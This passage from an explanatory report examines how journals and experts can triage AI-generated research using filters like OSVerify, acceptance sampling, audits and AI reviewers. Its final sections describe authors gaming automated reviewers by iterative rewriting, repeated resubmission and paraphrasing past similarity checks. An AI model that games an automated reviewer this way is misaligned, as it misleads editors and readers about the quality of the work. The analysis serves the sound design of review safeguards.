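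Universities could stop rewarding the number of papers, for instance by asking job candidates for their best five and ignoring the rest, much as the curl project stopped paying for bug reports. Journals can't make this rule themselves, but it is the one least likely to push papers elsewhere. If one more paper were worth $200 to an author instead of $2,000, a 5% chance of acceptance would be worth $10 instead of $100, which is less than the $50 of effort it takes to submit to any journal. A 40% chance would still be worth $80, so authors would keep submitting their better papers.

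## How can triage and sampling spend scarce expert time well?

Caps and fees may reduce the number of submissions, but reviewers still have to decide which of the remaining ones to read and how closely. When most submissions are unsound, triage can remove many of them before an expert looks. Experts can instead check a sample and accept the rest if most are sound.

### How many reviews does one sound result take?

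*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, by Nie, Ye and colleagues at Stanford (October 2026), proposes an aim for triage when AI systems produce many solutions to hard problems but only a few are right. In one-sided verification, a filter rejects as many unsound solutions as possible while losing at most a set share of the sound ones, say 5%. The paper limits false rejections because an expert can still catch an unsound solution that gets through, but nobody is likely to look again at a sound one that the filter rejects.

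For each sound solution the filter keeps, experts have to review this many solutions on average:

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) / (*p*(1 − FNR))

Here *p* is the base rate of sound solutions. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unsound solutions that the filter rejects, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of sound ones it rejects. The 1 counts the sound solution, and the fraction counts the unsound ones that get through with it.

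If 2% of solutions are sound and there is no filter, experts review an average of 50 to find each sound one. With a filter that rejects 80% of unsound solutions (the true negative rate, or TNR) and 5% of sound ones (the false negative rate, or FNR), they review about 11. Out of 1,000 solutions, 20 are sound, and the filter keeps 19 of those along with 196 unsound ones, so experts review 215 to find 19. Accuracy is a bad target for the filter because one that rejected everything would be 98% accurate but find no sound solutions.

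The base rate can be much lower than 2%. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a study in which Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia worked on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved four open ones on its own. Experts reading one answer per problem would read 175 for each success, or about 38 with the same filter.

The formula counts reviews but ignores how long each one takes. Unsound solutions that survive a filter presumably have subtle errors. If checking for those errors doubles the length of every review, experts do the equivalent of about 22 ordinary reviews for each sound result in the first example, instead of 11.

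### Propose an error, then check it

Nie and colleagues built a filter called OSVerify, which works in four steps:

1. An AI agent called the proposer splits the solution into two parts and then splits each part again, unless it is too simple to split. It examines the whole solution and every part, and lists possible errors.
2. A second agent, the validator, takes one of these errors at a time, with the full solution in front of it. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution, and repeats this judgement 16 times.
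3. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error received, because a single fatal error is enough.
4. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold. Users can set the threshold by running the filter on solutions they already know to be sound.

The method relies on the idea, which Leike also defends, that judging a specific suspicion is easier than finding the error. Nie and colleagues tested this with a weak model on proofs from the First Proof project. When the model judged whole proofs, it ranked an unsound one as more suspect than a sound one about 68% of the time. When it judged individual errors, it ranked a serious one above a harmless one about 90% of the time, though a stronger AI model, not a person, had decided which errors were serious.

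The second step is needed because AI systems report errors that don't exist. In *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), experts examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 263, so about one in six was a false alarm. Even a real mistake doesn't always undermine a paper.

A sound paper is also more likely to be rejected the more false alarms it receives. If the validator wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms, independently of each other, OSVerify will reject about 6% of sound papers that receive 3 false alarms and 45% of those that receive 30. Long papers will generally receive more, so a threshold that works for two-page solutions may be too strict for a 100-page proof.

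### How well does it work?

The researchers compared OSVerify with voting, in which a model judges the whole solution 16 times and the filter rejects it if enough verdicts are negative. They used 402 solutions to mathematics problems and deliberately chose weak models to imitate problems too hard for the system checking them. The table shows the share of unsound solutions each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the sound ones. All three columns use gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

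| Problems | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, a university competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify, also competition level | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof, from current research | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Averaged over the three sets, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer unsound solutions to review than voting did. The reduction rose to 57% after the researchers trained the validator on examples of serious and harmless errors. On the research problems, which are closest to the intended use, the reduction was 34% before this training and 41% after it. If 2% of solutions to such problems were sound, experts would review about 34 solutions for each sound one with voting, 23 with OSVerify and 20 with the trained version. These reductions are useful, but they still leave experts with well over the 11 reviews in the earlier example.

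More votes don't seem to be a substitute. On the Putnam problems, voting did no better with 64 verdicts than with 16, probably because the model kept missing the same errors.

These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best threshold for the same solutions they were testing. In a fairer test, they set the threshold on 100 other sound Putnam solutions, aiming to reject no more than 5% of sound solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 unsound solutions and 2 of 50 sound ones, while voting with the same 5% limit rejected none of the unsound ones. OSVerify rejected 4% of the sound solutions, but with so few tested, the true rate could be as high as 12%.

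Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem. In every preprint, it found a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's own models had missed. The researchers say that human experts confirmed these mistakes, but they don't name the experts. Liu reports the same result but helped write the OSVerify paper, so this isn't independent confirmation. The original authors did confirm some mistakes that OSVerify found in already published papers.

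The main conclusions of all 11 preprints survived revision. OSVerify was therefore useful as a referee, but a journal that rejected every paper with a confirmed mistake would have turned away 11 repairable results. The preprints also can't show how often OSVerify would reject a flawless paper, because all 11 had mistakes.

People also disagree about which mistakes are serious. At First Proof, some answers had flaws on the border between minor and major, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The right standard also depends on the work. A reader can correct a wrong sign in a sketch of a proof, but the same mistake in software that calculates drug doses could kill someone.

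### How factories sample

NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page from the US standards agency's handbook, traces acceptance sampling to the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. Inspectors couldn't test every bullet because testing used them up, but testing none could have been disastrous in battle. So they tested a random sample from each batch and used the results to accept or reject the whole batch.

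In a typical sampling plan, an inspector checks *n* items and accepts the batch if no more than *c* are faulty (Levinson, 2018). In the strictest version, *c* is zero. If a share *f* of a large batch is faulty, a sample of *n* items includes at least one faulty item with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Share of items that are faulty | Chance that a sample of 50 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
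|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | about 3,000 |

A clean sample proves less than people tend to think. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a simple rule. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* operations, the true complication rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. By the same rule, if a sample of 50 items has no faults, the fault rate could still be as high as 6%.

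For large batches, the sample size hardly depends on the batch size. If 1% of items are faulty, inspectors need to check about 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty item, whether the batch contains 30,000 or 3 million. They would have to check 189 items in a batch of 300, so sampling saves the most work on the largest batches.

Inspectors can check fewer items if they accept a higher risk of passing a bad batch. Part 2 of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), an international standard, covers one-off batches and generally allows about a 10% chance of accepting a batch at the quality level the plan is meant to reject. If that level is 1% faulty and no faulty items are allowed in the sample, inspectors need to check 230 items instead of 299. Strict plans also reject good batches. With a sample of 299 and no faulty items allowed, a batch with only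 0.1% faulty items fails about a quarter of the time.

The standards body ASTM adds that sampling saves effort only if the incoming goods are usually good enough to pass. If 98% of the solutions in a batch are wrong, nearly every sample will fail, and experts will learn only that they need to sort the batch some other way.

### Which work can experts sample?

Sampling suits large numbers of similar items whose faults do limited harm. *What is acceptance sampling?*, from the statistics software company Minitab, recommends it when testing is expensive compared with letting a faulty item through. Routine updates to a website's code are a good example, since a company may merge thousands and can undo a bad one.

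An editor can also check a paper's references by sampling. Suppose a paper has 60 references and AI invented 6 of them. An editor who checks 20 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one invented reference. If one turns up, the editor can send the paper back without checking the other 40.

But sampling doesn't work for the lines of a proof, where a single mistake can be fatal. It also doesn't help much with a collection of unrelated proofs. If experts find that 95 of 100 randomly chosen proofs are right, they have a reasonable estimate for the collection, but a mathematician who wants to use a particular theorem still doesn't know whether its proof is one of the wrong ones. A factory that buys 10,000 bolts can manage that uncertainty by ordering a few spares.

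Sampling is also likely to miss a rare but deadly flaw. If one of 10,000 machine-made designs would kill people, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Keyence, which makes measuring equipment, says in *Measurements Grouped by Work* that manufacturers generally inspect every item when a product supports life.

These figures hold only if experts notice every fault in the sample. If they catch only 60% of faults, they need to check about 500 items instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of finding a fault when 1% of items are faulty.

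### How deep should a review go?

Experts can choose a level of review between full and none. NIST quotes Harold Dodge, who helped popularise acceptance sampling, as saying in 1942 that inspection should be stricter for more important characteristics and looser as quality improves.

Triage starts with an estimate of expected harm, which is the chance of a fault multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a machine-written change to a web page has a 5% chance of a fault that would cost $2,000, for an expected harm of $100. A $200 review that catches 70% of faults would prevent $70 of harm on average, so it isn't worth doing. If the fault could instead corrupt payment records at a cost of $200,000, the same review would prevent an average of $7,000 of harm.

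The damage a mistake does depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. A software company can release new code to 1% of its users and withdraw it within an hour, but a builder can't withdraw a building's foundations. Even reversible mistakes do lasting harm if nobody notices them, so a team that relies on undoing mistakes also has to watch for them. A mathematician can withdraw a wrong theorem in a day, but other people may have to recheck every result that used it.

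The 5% is also a guess, though a tool's record can make it a better one. By the rule Eypasch and colleagues describe, a coding tool that has made 60 changes without a fault could still have a fault rate of up to 5%. For a tool that has made 3,000 faultless changes, the limit is 0.1%, so it makes sense to check the first tool's work more closely. When a company replaces the AI model inside a tool, the count should start again, because the old record describes a different system.

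| Work | Harm from a fault | Can someone undo it? | Sensible review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing typos on a website | Slight | Within minutes | Automated tests and a small sample |
| Changing how a shop calculates refunds | Moderate | Partly, if someone notices | One person reads the change |
| A proof that other papers will use | Moderate, but it spreads | Slowly | Formal verification, or a specialist reads all of it |
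| A new type of bridge | Deaths | No | A separate team repeats the calculations |

Reviewers should also ask whether their work could change the decision. If an application lacks half the required documents, the office will return it whatever an expert thinks of the rest, so the expert's time is better spent on an application whose outcome is still uncertain.

### Who reads the rejected pile?

Nobody will notice that a filter has rejected a sound paper unless someone also reads some of the rejected ones.

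In the earlier batch of 1,000 solutions, 20 are sound. Suppose the filter's stated loss rate for sound solutions is 5%, but it actually loses half of them. Experts then receive 206 solutions and find 10 sound ones, instead of receiving 215 and finding 19. They have no reason to be suspicious, because they don't know the batch contained 20.

A random audit can reveal the problem, but it takes a lot of work when sound solutions are rare. Here, 10 of the 794 rejected solutions are sound. Experts would have to read about 205 rejected solutions to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 10, and this would double their workload.

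Experts can reduce the work by sampling a larger share of the near misses than of the other rejected solutions. For example, they might read one in five of the 200 solutions that came closest to passing and one in twenty of the rest, or about 70 in total. Each sound solution they find would then count as five if it came from the first group and twenty if it came from the second. The estimate will be rough, but the audit is most thorough where mistakes are most likely.

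It takes even less expert time to test the filter on work already known to be sound, as Nie and colleagues did when they set their threshold. If the filter passes all of 60 such papers, its false rejection rate on papers of that kind is probably below 5%. Part 4 of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) provides plans for checking whether goods meet a declared quality level, with at most a 5% risk of contradicting a correct claim. An outside auditor could check a filter vendor's declared false rejection rate the same way.

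Both methods depend on knowing which work is sound, and experts get this wrong too. Nie and colleagues re-examined the Hard2Verify solutions and found that 5 of the 42 originally labelled valid were not. An audit should therefore have two people read any rejected paper that looks sound. It should also mix rejected papers with ones that passed, without telling the auditors which are which, so the filter's verdict doesn't influence them.

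### Good work that looks wrong

A filter can meet its overall limit on false rejections and still reject much of the most original work. Suppose the limit is 5%, and of 100 sound papers, 95 use familiar methods and 5 use unfamiliar ones. If the filter rejects 3 of the first group and 2 of the second, it meets the limit but rejects 40% of the papers that use unfamiliar methods.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof used algebraic number theory, and Liu says many mathematicians think the result deserves a top journal because the method was so novel. A filter trained to favour papers that resemble past successes on such problems might well have ranked it low.

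OSVerify should be less prone to this because it must identify a specific error before rejecting anything, which also gives the author something to answer. It could still make the same mistake, because it instructs the proposer to flag an important step if a competent reader couldn't fill in the missing justification by standard methods. An author with a new method is more likely to leave such a gap because there is no standard way to fill it. Tests on old competition problems won't show how often this happens.

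Editors could measure false rejections separately for unusual papers, though they would need enough known examples. They could also set aside perhaps 5% of expert hours for papers chosen at random before the filter runs, which would also make the filter harder for submitters to study. They could let any qualified reviewer rescue a few rejected papers a year.

The papers that people rescue should go into the filter's training data. Otherwise each new version learns only from papers that earlier versions let through, and can't learn that some of the rejected ones were good. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that human reviewers were better at spotting poor papers than at picking out the best, so a filter trained on their scores is probably safer for removing the worst submissions than for choosing which to publish.

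## How much of the reviewing can AI do?

AI can play four roles in expert review. It can check specific things, such as whether references exist or whether code produces the numbers in a paper. It can advise human reviewers on how to improve their reviews. It can write a separate review for people to read alongside the human ones. Or it can decide whether the work passes. Researchers have tested the first three roles on real papers, and the results differ a lot between roles.

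### Rerunning the numbers

Referees rarely rerun a paper's analysis, because getting someone else's data and code to work can take days. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT could help. The study randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and asked them to reproduce published social science results. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead and guided it as little as possible.

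Teams without AI succeeded about 94% of the time and teams with AI help about 91%, so the help made no measurable difference to the success rate. However, teams with AI help found fewer of the major errors in the papers. When ChatGPT led, the success rate was about 37%. Brodeur and colleagues still see a use for AI working alone where nobody would otherwise check the paper. That seems right, since a check that succeeds 37% of the time is better than no check.

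That figure may already be out of date. Coding agents, which write programs, run them and fix what fails, suit this job better than chatbots, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) has since reported success with them. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), an AI system reproduced one 1996 paper about as well as a human team that had spent around 45 hours on it. The human team was slightly more accurate on some demographic variables, while the AI system did better on the main finding.

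The human team also noticed that the paper didn't fully explain some of its measures, such as its racism scale. This created a risk that the team would try different versions until the numbers matched. An AI system that can try hundreds of versions in an hour has even more opportunity to do this.

A paper's conclusion can also be wrong even when its code reruns successfully. For example, if a survey question was misleading, rerunning the code will produce the same misleading result.

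### Helping people write better reviews

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that commented on reviewers' drafts for the ICLR 2025 conference. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. If a reviewer wrote that a figure was hard to understand, for example, the system might prompt them to say which part. It did not look for new problems in the paper, and reviewers could ignore the comments.

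The team randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received it, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because the system sent no feedback on 2,692 selected reviews that already looked good. But if we count every selected review without feedback as unrevised, the revision rate among all selected reviews would still be 22%.

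Two AI researchers compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The reviewers in this sample had all adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the average improvement was smaller.

The feedback had no clear effect on decisions. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is unsurprising, because the system asked reviewers to explain their existing points. At about 50 cents a review, the feedback was a cheap way to get clearer reviews, but it probably didn't save anyone time, since reviewers in the feedback group wrote slightly more and authors' replies to them were 6% longer.

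### An AI review for every paper

AAAI went further for its 2026 conference and gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review a clearly labelled AI review, as well as at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that their system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under $1 a paper. OpenAI donated the computing credits.

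The system examined each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in five stages. It could search the web for related work and run code to test the mathematics. It then drafted a review, criticised its own draft and revised it. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and AAAI did not remove any human reviewers to make room for them.

To test the system, the team had an AI model insert 783 errors into copies of published papers. The system found 64% of them, while a single request to the same kind of model found 43%. The system found 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the errors about a paper's significance.

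Authors and committee members then rated individual human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors (by 0.67 points) and thoroughness (by 0.48). They scored worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38) and for making technical errors of their own (by 0.22). About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

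These ratings are encouraging but probably too favorable. The team was evaluating its own system, and people chose whether to respond. Only 575 of the ratings of AI reviews came from authors, who liked those reviews more than committee members did. Authors also have less reason to resent a review that can't recommend rejection.

Among committee members, 47% said the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

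### Can AI beat the best human referee?

Authors can like a review even when its criticisms are wrong. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The human reviews were the published ones, and three AI models reviewed the same manuscripts with access to any code and supplementary files. The scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms, recording whether each was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had backed it up.

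| Reviewer | Correct points | Points that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human referee, but its correct points were more likely to matter. The other two models did about as well as the best human on the combined measure.

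However, these are shares of the points each reviewer made, and the AI models were limited to five points per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. The top-rated human reviewers made about twice as many fully useful points as GPT-5.2. That may be why the scientists judged GPT-5.2's whole review to be as good as or better than the best human review on only 49% of papers.

The limit may have held the models back. In a later benchmark that used AI to judge the points, raising the limit from 5 to 15 let a newer model, GPT-5.4, find 42% of the humans' fully useful points instead of 27%, with no loss of accuracy.

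The AI reviewers were good at laborious checks. One of them opened a physics paper's code and noticed that the text didn't make clear which version of a formula the researchers had used. The scientist judging this point said that reading the code takes too long to do regularly.

The models were worst at knowing what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The scientist replied that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps this information internally and doesn't expect authors to share it. The models also complained about missing information that was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 said that a study of air pollution in China had ignored a known bias in climate models, but the authors had explained in seven lines how they corrected for it.

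### Five AI reviews are not five opinions

A journal could easily order five AI reviews if each costs less than a dollar, but different AI reviewers tend to say the same things. Kim and colleagues paired every point in one review with every point in another review of the same paper. The two points were the same criticism in 21.0% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3.1% of pairs from two humans.

This sevenfold gap exists partly because the AI reviews are shorter, and a short list of major problems leaves less room for differences. Human reviews average 8.8 points, so each point has about 0.27 matches in another human's review (8.8 × 3.1%). AI reviews average 4.2 points, and each point has about 0.88 matches in another AI's review. The AI figure is still more than three times the human one, even though the three models came from different companies.

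Agreement among reviewers is a problem when their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 30% of serious errors. If they miss them independently, all five will miss only about 0.2% of these errors (0.3⁵). But suppose no AI reviewer can recognise a fifth of serious errors, and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each AI reviewer still misses 30% overall, but all five miss the same 20%, about 80 times as many as the independent reviewers.

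Correlated errors also make averaging scores less useful. If the errors in *n* scores have a pairwise correlation of *ρ*, the average is only as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of five AI scores is only as accurate as that of 1.7 independent ones, and even the average of a thousand is slightly less accurate than that of two. The real correlation between AI reviewers' errors is unknown, because the overlap that Kim and colleagues measured includes correct points as well as wrong ones.

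An editor could also mistake an error shared by several AI reviewers for a consensus. If five AI reviewers complain that a paper left out its analysis details, it may only be because they all lack information about how CERN works, whereas the same complaint from five physicists should worry the editor.

Replacing one human reviewer on a panel with an AI reviewer barely reduces the variety of criticism. Another human reviewer repeated 25.8% of a human's points, and an AI reviewer repeated 27.1%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human had raised, and 82% of those were correct. Replacing the whole panel with AI reviewers would lose much more. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts of the paper that a human reviewer did, but made only 46% of the same criticisms.

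### A journal with AI as its first reader

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for journals to combine AI and human review. It appeared in August in *Management Science*, where submissions rose 22% in 2025. In the proposed workflow, the journal's own AI system reviews each paper as soon as it arrives, and its authors either withdraw it or write a short response to the review. Human reviewers then receive the paper, the AI review and the response, and concentrate on whether the work is new and important. The AI review can't recommend acceptance or rejection, and a human editor makes that decision.

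They also model the effect on accuracy. Each reviewer forms an opinion of the paper's quality and then moves part of the way towards the AI review. If reviewers put weight *w* on the AI review, the average squared error in the editor's estimate is

*w*²*A* + (1 − *w*)²*H*/*m*

where *A* is the squared error of the AI review, *H* is that of one human reviewer and *m* is the number of human reviewers. Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but not the first, because they have all read the same AI review.

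In their main example, the AI review is less accurate than a human one (*A* = 2, *H* = 1.43), and two people share the hours that three used to spend. The extra time makes each of them more accurate, so *H* falls to 1.20. The table adds three other arrangements, calculated with the same formula.

| Arrangement, with the same total human hours | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Three reviewers, no AI | 0.48 |
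| Two reviewers, no AI | 0.60 |
| Two reviewers who put 20% weight on the AI review | 0.46 |
| Three reviewers who put 20% weight on the AI review | 0.38 |
| Two reviewers who put 50% weight on the AI review | 0.65 |

Bhargava and colleagues emphasise that two people with a mediocre AI review can beat three people without one. That is true here, but only by a small margin, and keeping the third person as well as the AI review would help far more. Their proposal therefore makes most sense for a journal that can't find three good reviewers.

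The result also depends on reviewers giving the AI review the right weight. In this example the best weight is 23%, very close to the assumed 20%. If reviewers gave it 50%, the journal would do better without AI. The model also assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to people's errors and that neither the AI nor people lean towards accepting or rejecting papers.

### Confidentiality, novelty and responsibility

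Many journals forbid reviewers to put manuscripts into AI tools because an unpublished idea could leak. Bhargava and colleagues reply that reviewers already do this in secret, and that a journal can run its own system with proper access controls. That would be safer than 20 reviewers using 20 private accounts. But unless the journal runs the model on its own computers, it still has to trust the supplier with the manuscripts. That can be awkward when the supplier competes with the people submitting papers, as OpenAI presumably did with some of those at AAAI.

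Another objection is that AI reviewers may favour familiar work. The most common complaint in written comments on AAAI's pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. Bhargava and colleagues would leave those judgements to people and test experimentally whether the AI review makes human reviewers harsher on unusual papers.

Their workflow, though, lets authors withdraw after seeing the AI review and before any person has read the paper. A doctoral student with a strange but good idea might give up then, and an experiment on reviewers wouldn't detect this. The journal could ask an editor to read a sample of the withdrawn papers.

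The objection about responsibility is strongest when AI makes the decisions, because a language model can't be held responsible for a bad one. Bhargava and colleagues therefore keep people responsible for every decision. This is a good answer as long as those people do more than agree with the AI review.

There is little evidence in favour of letting AI decide. Bhargava and colleagues cite a study of ICLR papers in which AI reviewers came close to matching human decisions but were weaker on novelty and theory. Matching human decisions is a low standard, given how often the NeurIPS committees disagreed. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records, cautions that a helpful review doesn't show that AI can evaluate papers reliably or accountably. Authors can also learn to write for an AI reviewer, which would make its decisions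 less reliable than tests on older papers suggest.

### Do people spend less time reviewing?

None of these studies measured whether AI reduces the total time people spend on a paper. Someone has to check the AI's comments, and the 45 scientists' work gives a rough idea of how long that takes. They spent 469 hours on about 3,900 judgements (some points had two judges), or roughly seven minutes each. At that rate, checking an AI review of four or five points would take about half an hour.

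Suppose three reviewers each spend six hours on a paper, for a total of 18 hours. If each also spends half an hour checking an AI review, the total rises to 19.5 hours. If the AI review saves each of them an hour of routine checks, the total falls to 16.5 hours. If it saves them no time but the journal drops one reviewer, the total falls to 13 hours.

AAAI's pilot was probably closest to the arrangement that takes 19.5 hours, since every human reviewer stayed. Respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long and gave them more to read. If two reviewers and one senior committee member per paper each spent half an hour on the AI review, the reading took about 34,000 hours in total. Producing the reviews cost less than $23,000 in computing. The errors found through the AI reviews may have justified the extra time, but the added reading doesn't relieve a shortage of reviewers. Shorter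 reviews would help, and so would showing only the most serious points.

In one example from Bhargava and colleagues, reviewers spend 10% less time and accuracy still improves, but this assumes that the AI review makes each hour of a reviewer's time about 28% more productive. They also leave out the time authors spend responding. If each of the 5,735 submissions that *Management Science* received in 2025 had needed a four-hour response, authors would have spent about 23,000 hours responding. That could still be fair, because AI has already saved authors time, and they know their own papers best, so they can often dismiss a wrong criticism in a minute by pointing to the right page.

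The large saving comes from using fewer human reviewers, and nobody has yet tested how that affects decisions. A journal could test this by randomly assigning some papers to three human reviewers and others to two human reviewers and an AI, then comparing the hours the human reviewers spend and the errors readers later find.

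## What happens to an automated filter once submitters adapt to it?

If a journal lets an AI reviewer decide which papers an expert reads, authors have a reason to write for the AI reviewer instead of for people. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually shorten this to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law, all of which can affect a filter that scores papers.

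### Four ways a score can mislead

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the filter's scores. A score is a paper's true quality plus some error, so the papers with the highest scores tend to be both good and overrated. Suppose quality and error both follow bell curves with the same spread, and the average quality is 5. A paper that scores 8 then has an expected quality of 6.5. This happens even if no author knows the filter exists. An editor can allow for it by discounting high scores.

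A simple discount fails if the filter occasionally makes huge errors. Suppose it scores nearly every paper perfectly but gives one in a thousand, at random, 5 points too many. If quality has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, papers that score between 8 and 9 have an average quality of 7.8. Papers that score above 9 have an average quality of only 5.4, because almost all of them received the extra 5 points by mistake. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a general version of this result. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring papers.

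Extremal Goodhart affects papers unlike any the filter was trained on. Suppose past papers reported between 3 and 10 experiments, and those with more experiments were better, so the filter learned to reward each extra experiment. An AI system then submits a paper with 80 shallow experiments. The past papers provide no evidence about the quality of a paper with that many, but the filter still gives it a very high score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolating beyond the data and notes that it is harder to anticipate than noise, because the relationship between the measured feature and quality can change sharply.

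In causal Goodhart, a feature accompanies quality without producing it. For example, careful authors tend to discuss their study's limitations. If a journal therefore requires a limitations section, careless authors will write one too, and its presence will no longer distinguish the two groups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI training. If good answers tend to be long because they are informative, selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better.

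Adversarial Goodhart includes deliberate gaming. The journal wants sound papers, but authors trying to get a paper accepted change whatever raises its score. They can also exploit the other weaknesses, for example by submitting repeatedly until they get a high score by chance.

### Ten tries at the same gate

Suppose a journal receives 100 sound papers and 100 weak ones, and its filter passes 95% of the sound papers and 10% of the weak ones. If each paper is submitted once, 95 sound papers and 10 weak ones pass, so about 90% of the papers that pass are sound.

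If authors can submit a paper up to ten times and the attempts are independent, a weak paper's chance of passing rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and nearly every sound paper passes too. The share of accepted papers that are sound falls to about 61%, although the filter is as accurate on each attempt as before. To bring a weak paper's chance back to 10%, the journal would have to cut the false acceptance rate per attempt to about 1%. A filter that strict would presumably reject more sound papers, and their authors would have to resubmit as well.

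Real attempts are seldom independent. If an author resubmits the same paper unchanged and the filter always gives it the same score, ten attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. An intermediate case is probably more realistic. Suppose half of weak papers have a flaw that the filter always catches, and the other half have an independent 20% chance of passing on each attempt. The filter still passes 10% of weak papers on the first attempt, but ten attempts raise this to 45%, compared with 65% if all attempts were independent.

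Authors can also submit a rejected paper to other journals. If ten journals buy the same filter, a weak paper that fails at one will probably fail at all of them, but so will a sound paper that the filter wrongly rejects. Using ten different filters gives both papers more chances to pass.

A limit of two attempts would cut the weak paper's chance of passing from 65% to 19%, if the attempts are independent. A journal that keeps past scores can also judge a paper on its average score rather than its best one. Extra attempts then give the journal more information about the paper instead of giving the author more chances. But the old scores would count against an author who has really fixed the paper, so an editor should be able to reset them.

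Limits and records work only if the journal recognises a resubmitted paper. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe a demonstration in which three differently worded manuscripts, each generated in about two hours, stayed below the warning thresholds of similarity checks. They also cite an analysis that found 411 effectively redundant papers among 3,465 studies based on a US health survey. To catch such papers, a journal has to compare their data and claims as well as their wording.

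### Practising at home

Authors can test a paper without using up attempts at the journal if they can run the same AI reviewer themselves, or one much like it. Such tools are easy to get, and QED Science's is free for researchers, according to JMIR.

An author can run the automated reviewer, have a chatbot rewrite part of the paper in response, and run the reviewer again. The author keeps the change if the score rises and otherwise reverts it. After enough rounds, the paper scores very well, even if its evidence hasn't changed. The journal receives only the final version, so it has no record of the earlier attempts.

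Adapting to the filter can also improve a paper. If the reviewer points out a missing control and the author runs the experiment, the higher score is deserved. A different reviewer can help separate real improvement from gaming. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises papers in response to an AI reviewer's comments. That reviewer's average score for 30 papers rose from 5.37 to 6.53, while a separate AI reviewer's rose only from 5.50 to 6.15. If the two use the scale the same way, nearly half of the gain came from suiting the first reviewer. Some of the rest may have come from preferences the two reviewers share.

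### When only the presentation changes

Several studies have tried to raise AI reviewers' scores without improving the science. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had an AI system rewrite 60 papers from ICLR 2026 once each, using an AI review as guidance. The average AI score rose by 0.45 points. Ananya's *Science News* article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* brought the problem to a wider audience in July 2026.

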